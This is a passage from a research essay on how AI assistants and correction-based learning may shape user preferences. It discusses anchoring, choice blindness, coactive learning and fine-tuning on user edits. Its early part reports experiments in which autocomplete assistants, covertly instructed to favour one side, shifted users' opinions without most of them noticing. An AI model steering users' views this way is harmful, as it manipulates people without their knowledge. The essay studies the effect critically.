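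The editors were working for Amazon, so the right standard here is the company's style guide, which specifies *entar*, rather than their own taste. Unless the guide changed after they did the work, an editor who left *darj* in place made an incomplete correction. The editor may have overlooked the word, decided it wasn't worth changing, or preferred it all along.

### Opinions after the writing is over

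A more direct way to test whether a preference has changed is to take the draft away, ask people what they think, and compare them with people who never saw it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues did this with 1,506 Americans in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). Participants wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others used an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

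People whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue in their posts that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Effort explains some of this, because the effect was largest among people who finished in less than 160 seconds. But it persisted at about half the size among those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences. Participants wrote 63% of the sentences entirely by themselves.

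Participants then answered a survey without the assistant. Among those who had used the favorable version, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical version moved answers the other way by a similar amount. Both effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. But saving effort or overlooking text can't explain them, because "yes" and "no" were equally easy to choose and there was no draft to check. So at least the opinions people reported had changed.

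People's views might have changed for good reasons. A suggestion about cyberbullying could remind someone of a real harm, just as the studio apartment reminded the student that she wanted somewhere unfurnished. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new arguments fully explain the change. People's posts leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument should build up gradually. Most people also failed to notice the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. This evidence is indirect. The survey also came in the same session, so it doesn't show how long the change lasted.

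To study how such suggestions get into people's writing, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026, *Reactive Writers*) interviewed 19 people who had just used a similar assistant, showing them a replay of their sessions, and reanalyzed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Interviewees said the suggestions interrupted them before they had worked out what to say, so they began by asking themselves whether they agreed with the suggested text. One had planned to write more about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because "they weren't wrong". Another deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society", which made the claim more cautious but kept the assistant's framing. Participants felt in control because they could reject or change any suggestion, but they couldn't control which ideas the assistant offered.

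On average, people took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% faster, because they spent time reading and judging its suggestions. Suggestions also seemed to affect the text people wrote themselves. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words. Some of that link would exist even if suggestions had no effect, since the assistant continues whatever the writer has just typed. But people were randomly assigned to one of two assistants, and the two groups wrote about different topics.

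A larger follow-up appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that more than 2,500 people across two experiments wrote about questions such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale. The shift also appeared among people who hadn't accepted any suggestions, so leaving the assistant's words in their essays can't be the only cause. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* adds that writing with the suggestions moved opinions more than reading the same arguments in a list, so the information in the arguments doesn't fully explain the effect.

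Warnings didn't help here either. Mor Naaman, who worked on both the 2023 and 2026 experiments, told Scientific American that the team warned people about the bias before or after they wrote and "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*).

Warnings work in some settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found in three classification experiments that telling people about possible AI mistakes made them less likely to copy a biased system's errors. In one, a general warning didn't stop people from following wrong suggestions while the system was helping, but it reduced the same errors when they later worked alone. Classification has right and wrong answers, so people who have been warned can check a suggestion against the case in front of them. A writer warned about bias can't check a sentence in an essay on the death penalty that way, and may see only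 a reasonable sentence they agree with.

Naaman writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help, so that he knows the original idea was his. This probably keeps a writer from being swayed by suggestions before deciding what to say, and it gives them something to compare the draft with. But everyone in Röttger's experiments also wrote their own paragraph first, and they still preferred the AI version most of the time.

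## Whether repetition settles preferences or only makes them consistent

Most of those experiments lasted a single session, but people who rely on an assistant may correct it for months. Suppose Ines travels to a meeting every month. On her second trip she again takes a hotel under €170 near a tram stop, and by the sixth she asks for one before the assistant suggests any. A developer who saw six matching requests would probably conclude that the assistant has learned what she wants.

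The six requests would look the same whether practice taught her that this sort of hotel suits her, or the two expensive airport hotels on the first trip set her idea of a normal price and she has stuck to it since.

### Two explanations for a steady answer

Charles Plott, one of the economists who had tried to discredit preference reversal, offered the more optimistic explanation in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His *discovered preference hypothesis* is that people have consistent preferences but act on them badly in unfamiliar situations. Their early choices are impulsive and erratic. With practice, feedback and something at stake, they learn what serves them and their choices settle down. This is a stronger claim than that Ines discovered something about connections, because Plott assumes that a preference exists before the person finds it.

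Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, argue that people often begin with only a range of values in mind. In their example, someone might pay $5 to $30 for an average bottle of wine and $10 to $50 for a rare one. If a shop asks $25 for the average bottle, she could go either way. If she says yes, for whatever reason, then to be consistent she must also accept the rare bottle at $25. The most she would pay for either bottle must now be at least $25, and higher for the rare one. Her later answers fit together, but they would have fit together just as well around a different number. The researchers call this *coherent arbitrariness*.

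Researchers can tell the two explanations apart by giving people different starting numbers at random and then letting them practice. If Plott is right, the groups' answers should converge as people find their real preferences. If the starting number sets the level permanently, each group's answers should become consistent, but the gap between the groups should remain.

### Pricing an unpleasant noise

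Ariely and colleagues first showed that an irrelevant number could change how much people would pay for ordinary goods. They presented 55 business students with six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number, then named the most they would pay. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball, so they seemed to know which was worth more without knowing how much either was worth.

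Students might have had little experience of buying keyboards, so the researchers next used something people could sample in full before pricing it. They played 132 people a 30-second high-pitched scream through headphones. They then asked some, hypothetically, whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others the same question with 50 cents, and asked a control group neither. Over nine rounds, everyone named the smallest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The rules rewarded honest answers much as the casino's had.

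The 50-cent group asked for an average of 60 cents and the 10-cent group for 40. Prices fell somewhat with practice, but they fell in both groups, and the researchers found no sign of the gap closing. Meanwhile, people responded sensibly to the length of the noise. The results roughly fit

$$\text{price} = k \times f(\text{length})$$

where $f$ describes how much worse a longer noise is and $k$ sets the overall level. The starting number changed $k$, but the ratios between the prices for different lengths were about the same in every group.

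People can adjust consistently to change even when their starting point is wrong, which is a problem for anyone trying to infer their wishes from those adjustments. If hotels cost 20% more in Copenhagen than in Tallinn and 20% less in Vilnius, Ines might set limits of €204 in Copenhagen, €170 in Tallinn and €136 in Vilnius. If she had kept her original Tallinn limit of €120, she might have set €144, €120 and €96. Either set would suggest that she knows what she wants, but neither is evidence that the overall level is right.

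The first number people see tends to keep influencing them even after they see others. In another experiment, 44 students heard three different noises, each with its own suggested payment. The amounts rose from one noise to the next for one group and fell for the other.

| Suggested payments, in order | Price for first noise | Second noise | Third noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¢, 50¢, 90¢ | 33.5¢ | 43.5¢ | 45.3¢ |
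| 90¢, 50¢, 10¢ | 72.8¢ | 63.2¢ | 63.1¢ |

By the third noise, both groups had seen the same three amounts. If people were treating the amounts as information, the order shouldn't have mattered. But the group that began with 90 cents still asked for more than the other group, even though it had just seen 10 cents. The later amounts had some effect, since the gap between the groups shrank from 39 cents to 18.

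Competition did not remove the influence of an arbitrary starting price. Ariely and colleagues ran auctions in which people bid the payment they would accept to listen to a noise. The three lowest bidders listened to it, and each received the fourth-lowest bid. People who had started from 10 cents earned an average of 8 cents per noise, while those who had started from a dollar earned 59 cents. Bids within each auction converged, but toward that group's own arbitrary level. Colleagues who share an assistant might come to agree on a hotel budget in the same way, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the budget is sensible.

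But the influence was narrow. In one version of the experiment, which used noises lasting minutes, people with high Social Security numbers asked for much more money than people with low ones ($5.76 against $3.55). Everyone then ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, and the numbers made no detectable difference to the rankings. On average, the noise ranked just below missing a bus by a few seconds and just above finding that the milk had gone off. This fits Kivetz and colleagues' view that people's broad dispositions are steadier than the way they translate them into specifics. Ines may reliably prefer a tram stop to an airport, even if the €170 figure is arbitrary.

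Scales other than money have this problem too. When people chose between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade, those first asked about one minute of noise would put up with an average of 82 seconds, while those first asked about three minutes would put up with 162. A 90-minute connection could be just as arbitrary as a price.

### How well the anchoring results hold up

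Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the nine-round noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Those who started from 50 euro cents asked for 29% more than those who started from 10, compared with 50% more in the original, and the 29% gap could have been due to chance. It also depended on counting every price above 100 cents as 101, as the original study did. Without that step, the two groups' averages were almost identical.

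Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, objected that this was not a failure to replicate. Nearly half of the Bologna prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low starting number to pull them down. The results were also too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a sizable one. Simonsohn gets the Social Security result every year in his class. Both criticisms of the replication seem right to me. A study that small can't settle much either way, and Maniadis and colleagues warn against relying on it alone. They also could not compare the two sets of results in detail, because the data from the original noise experiment no longer exist.

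Larger reviews suggest a real but smaller anchoring effect. Maniadis, in *Anchoring in economics*, describes a meta-analysis of 53 studies of prices that found a moderate overall effect, weaker than early reports. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers more kinds of judgment, found a large effect, but little or none in some conditions, including when the starting number was random. Incentives made no discernible difference in the studies of prices but were associated with weaker anchoring in the broader review.

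An assistant doesn't pick its suggestions at random. The €185 hotel came from a search, so Ines had some reason to think it reflected the market. In the 53 studies, anchoring was stronger when the number wasn't random, and some of that extra influence may be sensible. But when a number is uninformative, explaining where it came from doesn't reliably reduce anchoring. In the online experiment reported in *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness*, telling people more about how the number had been set made anchoring stronger, the opposite of the predicted effect.

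### Which kinds of practice help

Some evidence supports Plott. Bateman, Burgess and colleagues (2008), in *Learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, tested both explanations in surveys of what people would pay for public goods. In such surveys, people often say whether they would pay a certain amount, then whether they would pay a higher or lower one. The first amount tends to influence the second answer. When people went through the questions repeatedly, this anchoring faded and their answers converged on what standard economic theory predicts. Bateman and colleagues rejected both coherent arbitrariness and the idea that people have well-formed values from the start.

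Respondents may have been learning both how such questions work and what they valued, and either kind of learning would make their answers more orderly. *Testing preference formation in learning design contingent valuation (LDCV) using advanced information* uses surveys about renewable energy in Chile to describe ways of distinguishing values that people discover through repetition from values that are consistent but shaped by the preceding amount. The conflict with the noise experiments is hard to resolve because the two kinds of study differ in what people priced, how they answered and what they could learn between rounds.

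The type of practice may matter more than the amount. In Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), *Constructing Stable Preferences*, 84 students learned about unpleasant noises that varied in loudness, length and how many points they were worth. The points largely determined the students' pay. Some students only read descriptions, and some also heard the noises. Others made easy choices between noises that were equally loud and long but worth different numbers of points. The rest made hard choices, such as whether to accept a louder noise for more points. Everyone then made 45 hard choices among new noises and finally rated them all.

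Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often a choice contradicted the final ratings. These contradictions became less common over the 45 choices in every group except the one that had started with hard choices. They take this to mean that hard choices had already stabilized that group's preferences. However, the total number of contradictions did not differ significantly between the groups they had planned to compare, which weakens the evidence. The groups differed more clearly in confidence. Students who had started with easy choices felt surer of their preferences than those who had started with hard ones, but were no more consistent.

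Many corrections are easy choices. Ines can easily say she would rather land at eight in the evening than at one in the morning. Deciding whether being able to walk to the meeting is worth another €40 is harder, and she would learn more about what she values by doing it. If the result applies here, an assistant that mostly offers obvious fixes could make her confident about her preferences without settling them.

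In a further study, 39 students chose 12 times among three microwave ovens, then rated all the models. They became faster at choosing, and the share of choices that contradicted their ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. Random choices would have contradicted the ratings roughly two-thirds of the time, so even the practiced students were not very consistent. The later choices were also made closer in time to the ratings, so they would have matched the ratings better even if the students' preferences had simply drifted.

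These measures capture consistency, which both explanations predict. Hoeffler and Ariely did not give the students different starting points and check whether their preferences converged. They point out that experience can change tastes permanently. Many people start with light, sweet beers and come to like bitter ones, which is different from getting better at identifying a preference they already had.

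### Reasons that come to mind first

Before the seventh trip, the assistant writes to Ines, "Last time you asked for a hotel under €170 near a tram stop. Shall I look for the same?" The reminder saves her time and may stop her from forgetting something she cares about. It also shows her an old correction just as she decides what to ask for now. Three lines of research suggest how this might affect her answer, but they used mugs, holidays and photographs, so applying them to an assistant's reminder is inference.

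One is *query theory*, Weber and Johnson's idea that the reasons people recall first suppress later ones. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007) tested it on the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more when they own it. They gave some participants a mug and asked how much money they would accept for it. Others had no mug and chose between getting one and getting various sums of money. Participants typed their thoughts as they decided.

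Owners tended to think first of reasons to keep the mug, and non-owners thought first of reasons to take the money. Their valuations could have caused this order rather than resulted from it, so the researchers also told people which kind of reason to list first. When both groups had to start with the reasons they would normally have thought of second, the difference between their valuations largely disappeared.

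The assistant's reminder may likewise bring to mind the reasons for the tram stop. Ines remembers that the tram was punctual and the room was quiet, but has more trouble recalling why she used to want to walk. She would be more likely to recall those reasons if the assistant asked what mattered to her on this trip before mentioning the old request. For the 90-minute connection, mentioning the old request first could help her, since thinking about missed flights might keep her from accepting a tight change to get a cheap ticket.

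### Choosing something and then liking it more

A reminder that she chose the tram hotel could also make Ines like it more. In *choice-induced preference change*, people raise their opinion of something because they picked it and lower their opinion of what they turned down. Jack Brehm reported the effect in 1956. In the usual experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and rate everything again. Researchers then calculate the *spread*:

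$$\text{spread} = (\text{change in rating of the chosen item}) - (\text{change in rating of the rejected item})$$

For decades, psychologists took a positive spread, a widening of the gap between people's ratings of the option they chose and the one they rejected, as proof that choosing had changed their preferences. Chen and Risen (2010) showed that this spread would appear even if preferences never changed, because ratings are imprecise and a choice gives further evidence of what someone already liked.

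Suppose Ines's real opinion of hotel A is 7 out of 10 and of hotel B is 6, but on a careless first pass she rates both 6.5. When she has to choose, she picks A 75% of the time because she does like it better. Her second ratings are accurate. If she chose A, its rating has gone up by half a point and B's has gone down by half a point, for a spread of 1. If she chose B, the spread is −1. On average,

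$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times (-1) = 0.5$$

so the experiment reports a preference change that did not happen. Chen and Risen confirmed the problem by having people rate items twice and choose only afterward. A positive spread still appeared between the two ratings, and a choice that came later could not have caused it.

Developers can make the same mistake with correction logs. If users who replaced a formal draft with a casual one later rate casual drafts more highly, making that choice may have changed their taste, or they may have preferred casual drafts all along.

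Some researchers have answered the objection by comparing the usual experiment with Chen and Risen's version to see whether choosing before the second rating adds anything. Others make sure the choice can't reveal a preference. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) asked people to choose between holiday destinations they could not see, then told them which one they had picked. People rated that destination more highly afterward, but not when a computer had made the choice. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled experiments that avoided the statistical problem and still found a moderate effect. So the effect seems to be real, though the older studies probably exaggerated it.

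*Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* cites reports of constructed preferences that lasted for years and others that faded within minutes. Simon (2008) questions whether it is desirable for them to last, since a preference constructed for one decision would then restrict many later ones. An assistant with a memory could restrict later decisions in a similar way, even if the person's own preference fades quickly. Ines may have stopped caring about trams by the time she got home, but the assistant stored her request and still brings them up every month.

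If she comes to like the tram hotel more because she believes she chose it, the reminder should have less effect when the assistant says a colleague picked the hotel. It should also have little effect on her refusal to land after midnight, because choice tends to change weak preferences more than settled ones.

### Defending a choice one never made

The assistant's record may also be wrong. Ines said she would accept a hotel near a tram stop, but a summary of her past requests could easily list this as a preference.

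People often don't notice when they are given something other than what they chose. In the original demonstration of choice blindness, in 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked participants to explain their choice. On some trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. Many explained why they had chosen a face they had just turned down, sometimes mentioning details that the face they had actually chosen didn't have.

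Accepting a choice they did not make can also affect what people choose next. In later experiments by the same group, participants who had accepted the face they originally rejected as their own choice became more likely to pick it when they chose between the same pair again. This avoids Chen and Risen's objection, because the participants' real first choice was evidence that they preferred the other face. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change Through Choice*, also discuss coherent arbitrariness, in which an accidental starting point can persist through a longer series of decisions.

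Faces are a matter of taste, and participants had only seconds to look at them. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) tested political opinions, which people might be expected to know better. Participants filled in a survey, the researchers secretly reversed some of the answers, and participants then reviewed the altered survey. They corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, their opinions on the same issues had moved toward the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had also given arguments for the false answers.

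That is fairly close to an assistant reading back a faulty record, although Ines could scroll up and check her old messages. If the assistant tells her that she prefers tram stops, she may agree, think of how pleasant trams are in winter, and start asking for them herself. Asking for her reasons can reveal that she wants something only as a means to something else, but if the assistant has misreported her request, explaining it could help make her really want what the assistant got wrong. Showing her what she originally wrote before asking why would be safer.

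## A mathematical account of learning from corrections

A system that learns from corrections has to work back from what people changed to what they wanted. Many methods assume that people weigh how much a correction would improve the output against the trouble of making it. If the assistant produces an output $y$, the probability that a person replaces it with $c$ is

$$P(c \mid y) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,[\,R(c) - \lambda\, d(c,y)\,]\big)$$

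Here $R(c)$ is the person's *reward*, or how much they value $c$, $d(c,y)$ is the size of the change, and $\lambda$ is how much effort a given amount of change takes. The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its total over every possible correction, including leaving $y$ alone, gives the actual probabilities. The number $\beta$ measures how consistently the person chooses. When $\beta$ is zero, they pick at random, and when it is large, they almost always pick the correction with the best balance of reward and effort.

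An invented example shows how the terms interact. Jonas gives a talk to his colleagues every month and wants it to last 10 minutes. The assistant's first script lasts 4. Suppose that missing his target costs him the square of the error in minutes, and that editing costs half the square of the change, so $\lambda = 0.5$. His likeliest edit is the length $c$ that maximises

$$-(c-10)^2 - 0.5\,(c-4)^2$$

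The slope of this expression is zero when $2(10-c) = c-4$, which gives $c = 8$. Past 8 minutes, writing more would be more trouble to him than it was worth.

A developer who sees only this edit can't tell what Jonas wants. Someone who wanted an 8-minute talk and didn't mind editing would have done the same, and so would someone who wanted 12 minutes and found editing twice as tiresome as Jonas does.

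When effort grows with the square of the change, tiny edits take almost no effort, so Jonas would always make another small improvement. If every minute of change instead took a flat 4 points of effort, he would still lengthen the first script to 8 minutes. After that, he would leave an 8-minute script alone every month, because the next bit of improvement would be worth less than the effort. He would stop correcting the assistant even though he still wanted 10 minutes.

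### Pushing a robot's arm

Roboticists worked out much of this mathematics while studying how people correct a machine by hand. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot arm that carries a mug too high above a table until someone pushes the arm down. Older controllers treated such a push as a disturbance, so the arm rose again as soon as the person let go. Bajcsy and colleagues instead treated it as evidence about what the person wanted.

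Their robot scores a path by adding up its features, such as the mug's height, each multiplied by a weight. It doesn't know the right weights. It assumes that people are more likely to push it onto paths that score well by the right weights and that don't take much force to reach. After a push it works out the path the person seems to have in mind and updates its weights:

$$\text{new weights} = \text{old weights} + \text{step size} \times (\text{features of pushed path} - \text{features of planned path})$$

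If the pushed path is lower, the weight on height falls and the robot carries the mug lower for the rest of the task. Under the researchers' approximations, the effort term drops out of this update, so the robot follows the direction of the push without estimating how much further the person would have pushed if pushing took no effort.

Ten people tried the arm on three tasks, such as keeping a cup upright. The learning arm needed less force and less of their time than an arm that gave way and then returned to its planned path, and it did the tasks better. The researchers couldn't observe anyone's private preferences, so they chose the correct path themselves and showed it to participants beforehand. That was a sensible way to test the algorithm, but it meant participants had nothing to discover about what they wanted.

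Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the idea to almost any human response. They treat each response as a choice from a set of options, where better options are exponentially more likely. A person who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it continue. When a person picks the better of two outputs, the options are those two outputs, and setting $\beta = 1$ gives the formula engineers use to train reward models.

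Their version for corrections has no separate term for effort, so a developer who applied it to Jonas's script would take 8 minutes as the best guess at what he wanted. They also warn that the robot has to assume which options the person was choosing from, and may be wrong. Ines took a €165 room after seeing only a few hotels. If the assistant treats this as a choice from every room in Tallinn, it will greatly overestimate how much she liked the room.

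In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) include both effort and consistency, and let the robot estimate $\beta$ from the person's behaviour. In one simulation, the robot had features for speed, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. The demonstration kept a cup away from the person's body, which the robot had no feature for. No set of weights explained the demonstration well, so the robot's estimate of $\beta$ was low and it learned almost nothing about the weights.

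This could help an assistant notice a missing requirement. If it tracked only price and arrival time, Ines's objection to the cheap flight through Frankfurt would look erratic, and a low $\beta$ would give it good reason to ask her what was wrong. But Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a wish that its model leaves out for a little noise, especially if the model is flexible enough to explain almost anything.

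People often need several corrections to convey one wish. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li and Canberk, 2021) describes a robot that interprets the corrections so far as a sequence. According to the paper, earlier methods either learned from each correction separately or waited for the final result, and users conveyed their objective best with the new method. The method helps when all the corrections express the same wish, but Ines may have changed her mind partway through her sequence of messages about the hotel.

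### Why small improvements are enough

If Jonas stops at 8 minutes, copying his edit gives the assistant the wrong target. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) shows that the assistant can still learn what he wants if his edits improve the output enough and his wishes stay the same. In *coactive learning*, the system proposes something, the person returns a better version, though not necessarily the best one, and the system learns from the difference.

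Let $U$ be how useful an output is to the person, $y_t$ the output in round $t$, $\bar y_t$ the corrected version and $y_t^*$ the best possible one. The correction is *informative* if

$$U(\bar y_t) - U(y_t) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big[U(y_t^*) - U(y_t)\big] - \xi_t$$

The bracket is the most the person could have gained, and $\alpha$ is the share of that gain a correction must capture. The slack $\xi_t$ covers corrections that capture less than that share or make things worse. Jonas's first edit cuts his squared error from 36 to 4, so it captures 32/36, or 89%, of what he could gain.

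The update has the same form as the robot's. Suppose an assistant scores hotels by price, in tens of euros, and by distance from the meeting, in kilometres, with both weights starting at zero. It offers Ines a €110 hotel 4 km away, and she replaces it with a €120 hotel 1 km away. Each weight changes by the difference between the two hotels, to +1 for price and −3 for distance. The assistant has correctly inferred that she prefers closer hotels, but it has also wrongly inferred that she prefers more expensive ones, so on a later trip it offers a €150 hotel when an equally close one is €110. She switches to the cheaper one, and the weight on price falls by 4, to −3. Both weights now have the right sign, although Ines never explained how she trades price against distance.

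Shivaswamy and Joachims measure *regret*, the average amount by which the system's outputs fall short of the best possible ones. If the person's utility is a weighted sum of features, then after $T$ rounds

$$\text{average regret} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t \;+\; \frac{2B\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

where $w_*$ is the person's true weights, $\lVert w_*\rVert$ is their overall size and $B$ limits the size of the features. The second term halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples. The first is the average slack divided by $\alpha$, and it disappears only if the corrections are reliable.

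In the proof, the system always offers the output it scores highest, so the person's correction never scores higher under the system's current weights. This keeps the weights from growing faster than $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Each improvement by the person's true standard also increases the learned weights' alignment with the true ones. The total improvement can't outgrow the weights, so it is also limited to a multiple of $\sqrt{T}$. The average improvement per round therefore shrinks as the rounds continue. Each correction captures at least a share $\alpha$ of the gap between the system's output and the best one, so the average gap must shrink as well.

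That argument adds up improvements measured against one fixed set of true weights. If Ines pays more for a central hotel in March and chooses a cheap, distant one in April because her taste has changed, the two updates can cancel out, and nothing guarantees that the corrections will ever get smaller.

There is some evidence that people's everyday behaviour provides real improvements on a system's output. Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 students answering questions with Google, some of whom got deliberately scrambled results. The researchers moved the links each student had clicked to the top of the list. Five assessors judged the new ranking better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. The study didn't test whether what the students wanted stayed the same.

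Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, adapted the method to language models, whose scoring is too complicated for the original proof. Their bound replaces the second term with the errors of the model that learns to tell better texts from worse ones. In their tests, learning from improved drafts was faster than learning from the usual comparisons of two model outputs, even when the improvements were weak or noisy. One advantage is that the person supplies one of the two versions, so the model doesn't have to produce it by chance. They too assume one unchanging reward that only the user knows.

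### Fine-tuning on users' edits

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) compare three ways to train on a record of drafts and edits. The developer can train the model to imitate the edited versions, treat each edited version as preferred to its draft, or train the model to reduce the amount of editing. The best choice depends on the users and the data. Imitation works well when people keep editing until the text is what they want, while preference pairs only require that each edit improve the draft.

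The theory describes the user as a fixed probability $q(y' \mid x, y)$ of turning draft $y$ into $y'$ for a request $x$. For the first two methods, it adds what the researchers call the *balance equation*:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x,y)}{q(y \mid x,y')} = \frac{\pi_*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_*(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_*$ gives the probabilities with which an ideal assistant would produce each output. Suppose Ines changes "Hi" to "Dear" in 60% of the emails that open with it, and "Dear" to "Hi" in 20%. The ideal assistant should then write "Dear" three times as often as "Hi", or 75% of the time. If the assistant starts by always writing "Hi", 60% of her edited emails will say "Dear". If it learns to match those and she edits again, the share rises to 72%, then 74.4%, and it settles at 75%.

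Misra and colleagues prove that this happens in general if the user always has a chance of at least $\gamma$ of turning a draft into the best response. Each round of editing then multiplies the distance between the assistant's outputs and the ideal ones by at most $1-\gamma$. One of their algorithms repeatedly retrains the assistant on its users' latest edits, and they prove that its average regret shrinks toward zero.

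The balance equation misrepresents what people want when correcting in one direction takes more effort than correcting in the other. Ines can delete a closing paragraph with a keystroke, but writing one takes several minutes. Say she would like one in half her emails. She deletes half of those the assistant writes but adds one to only 5% of the emails that lack it. Retraining on her edits would leave closing paragraphs in about 9% of her emails, and the theory would treat her reluctance to write them as a preference for shorter emails.

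The ideal depends only on the amount of editing and a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Misra and colleagues note that users may not be aware of their own preferences, but their model of the user doesn't change as the user learns. The users in their experiments didn't change either. The language model Qwen 3 32B simulated them, editing emails and summaries to fit a hidden list of preferences. "Strong" users applied the whole list, and "weak" users applied only part of it each time.

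On summaries, imitating strong users' edits cut the average amount of editing, relative to the draft's length, from 0.95 to 0.54. Imitating weak users' edits barely helped, at 0.93, which fits the theory. Combining imitation with preference pairs lowered the figure to 0.21 for strong users and 0.36 for weak users. The researchers leave tests with people for later work.

### Jonas's talk with a fixed wish

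In Jonas's case, imitation can be as simple as using this month's edited script as the starting point for the next. If he wants $w$ minutes and the draft lasts $y$, his likeliest edit is

$$c = \frac{w + \lambda y}{1 + \lambda}$$

and the gap that remains is

$$w - c = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,(w-y)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, each edit leaves a third of the gap to 10 minutes. The script lasts 8 minutes in the first month, 9.33 in the second and 9.78 in the third, and it keeps approaching 10. If editing were more trouble, the script would still approach 10, but more slowly. This is a small example of the coactive result, because the edits together lead to the length he wants even though no single edit specifies it.

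### When the wish moves toward the draft

Now suppose that reading each draft moves Jonas's wish 20% of the way toward that draft before he edits, and that the change lasts. Everything else stays the same. The 20% figure is invented. The joke experiment measured a pull on ratings given on the spot, not on lasting wishes.

| Month | Fixed wish | Edited script | Moving wish | Edited script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
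| 1 | 10 | 8.00 | 8.80 | 7.20 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.33 | 8.48 | 8.05 |
| 3 | 10 | 9.78 | 8.39 | 8.28 |
| 4 | 10 | 9.93 | 8.37 | 8.34 |
| Eventually | 10 | 10.00 | 8.36 | 8.36 |

The gap starts at 6 minutes. Jonas's wish closes 20% of it, and his edit leaves a third of the rest, so each month ends with $0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{4}{15}$ of the gap it began with. His wish moves by 20% of the gap every month, which adds up to

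$$0.2 \times 6 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{4}{15} + \left(\tfrac{4}{15}\right)^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{1.2}{1 - \tfrac{4}{15}} = \frac{18}{11} \approx 1.64$$

He and the assistant therefore agree at $10 - 1.64 = 8.36$ minutes. If the first script had lasted 16 minutes, the gap would have been the same size in the other direction, and they would have agreed at $10 + 1.64 = 11.64$ minutes.

In both cases the corrections shrink to zero and Jonas sincerely says that the script is the right length. The assistant even seems to learn faster when his wish changes than when it is fixed, because his corrections, starting from the 4-minute draft, total 4.36 minutes rather than 6. A developer who measures success by how little editing he does would therefore prefer the case where his wish changes, even though he ends up with a script further from the length he first wanted.

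The problem wouldn't be visible in the record of Jonas's edits. Someone who had wanted 8.36 minutes all along, and found editing slightly less trouble ($\lambda = \tfrac{4}{11}$), would have turned the same 4-minute draft into scripts of 7.20, 8.05 and 8.28 minutes, the same lengths as Jonas's in each month. A system that estimated $\beta$ would rate Jonas as perfectly consistent. Distinguishing the two people requires information from outside the record, such as how the same person edits a different starting draft.

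The coactive bound still holds, but it is less reassuring. Each edit captures 89% of the possible gain, judged by what Jonas wants at that moment. Judged by his original wish for 10 minutes, the first edit captures 78%, the second 52% and the third 22%, and the share keeps falling. The slack term must cover this shortfall, so it never disappears, and no one can measure it from the edits.

Effort now also affects where Jonas ends up, whereas with a fixed wish it only slowed him down. The longer a draft stays wrong, the more time it has to change what he wants. He would settle at 8.8 minutes if editing took no effort, and at about 7.4 minutes if $\lambda = 2$.

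The result depends heavily on the change in Jonas's wish being permanent. Suppose the draft shifts his wish 20% of the way toward its own length while he is editing, but by the next month he wants 10 minutes again. His first edit still brings the script to 7.20 minutes. The next two bring it to 8.69 and 9.39, and it eventually reaches 10. An influence that wears off between corrections slows learning, but the assistant still learns the length he originally wanted, at least if it keeps updating and he keeps editing. The evidence on how long constructed preferences last is mixed, so either a permanent or a temporary change could be realistic.

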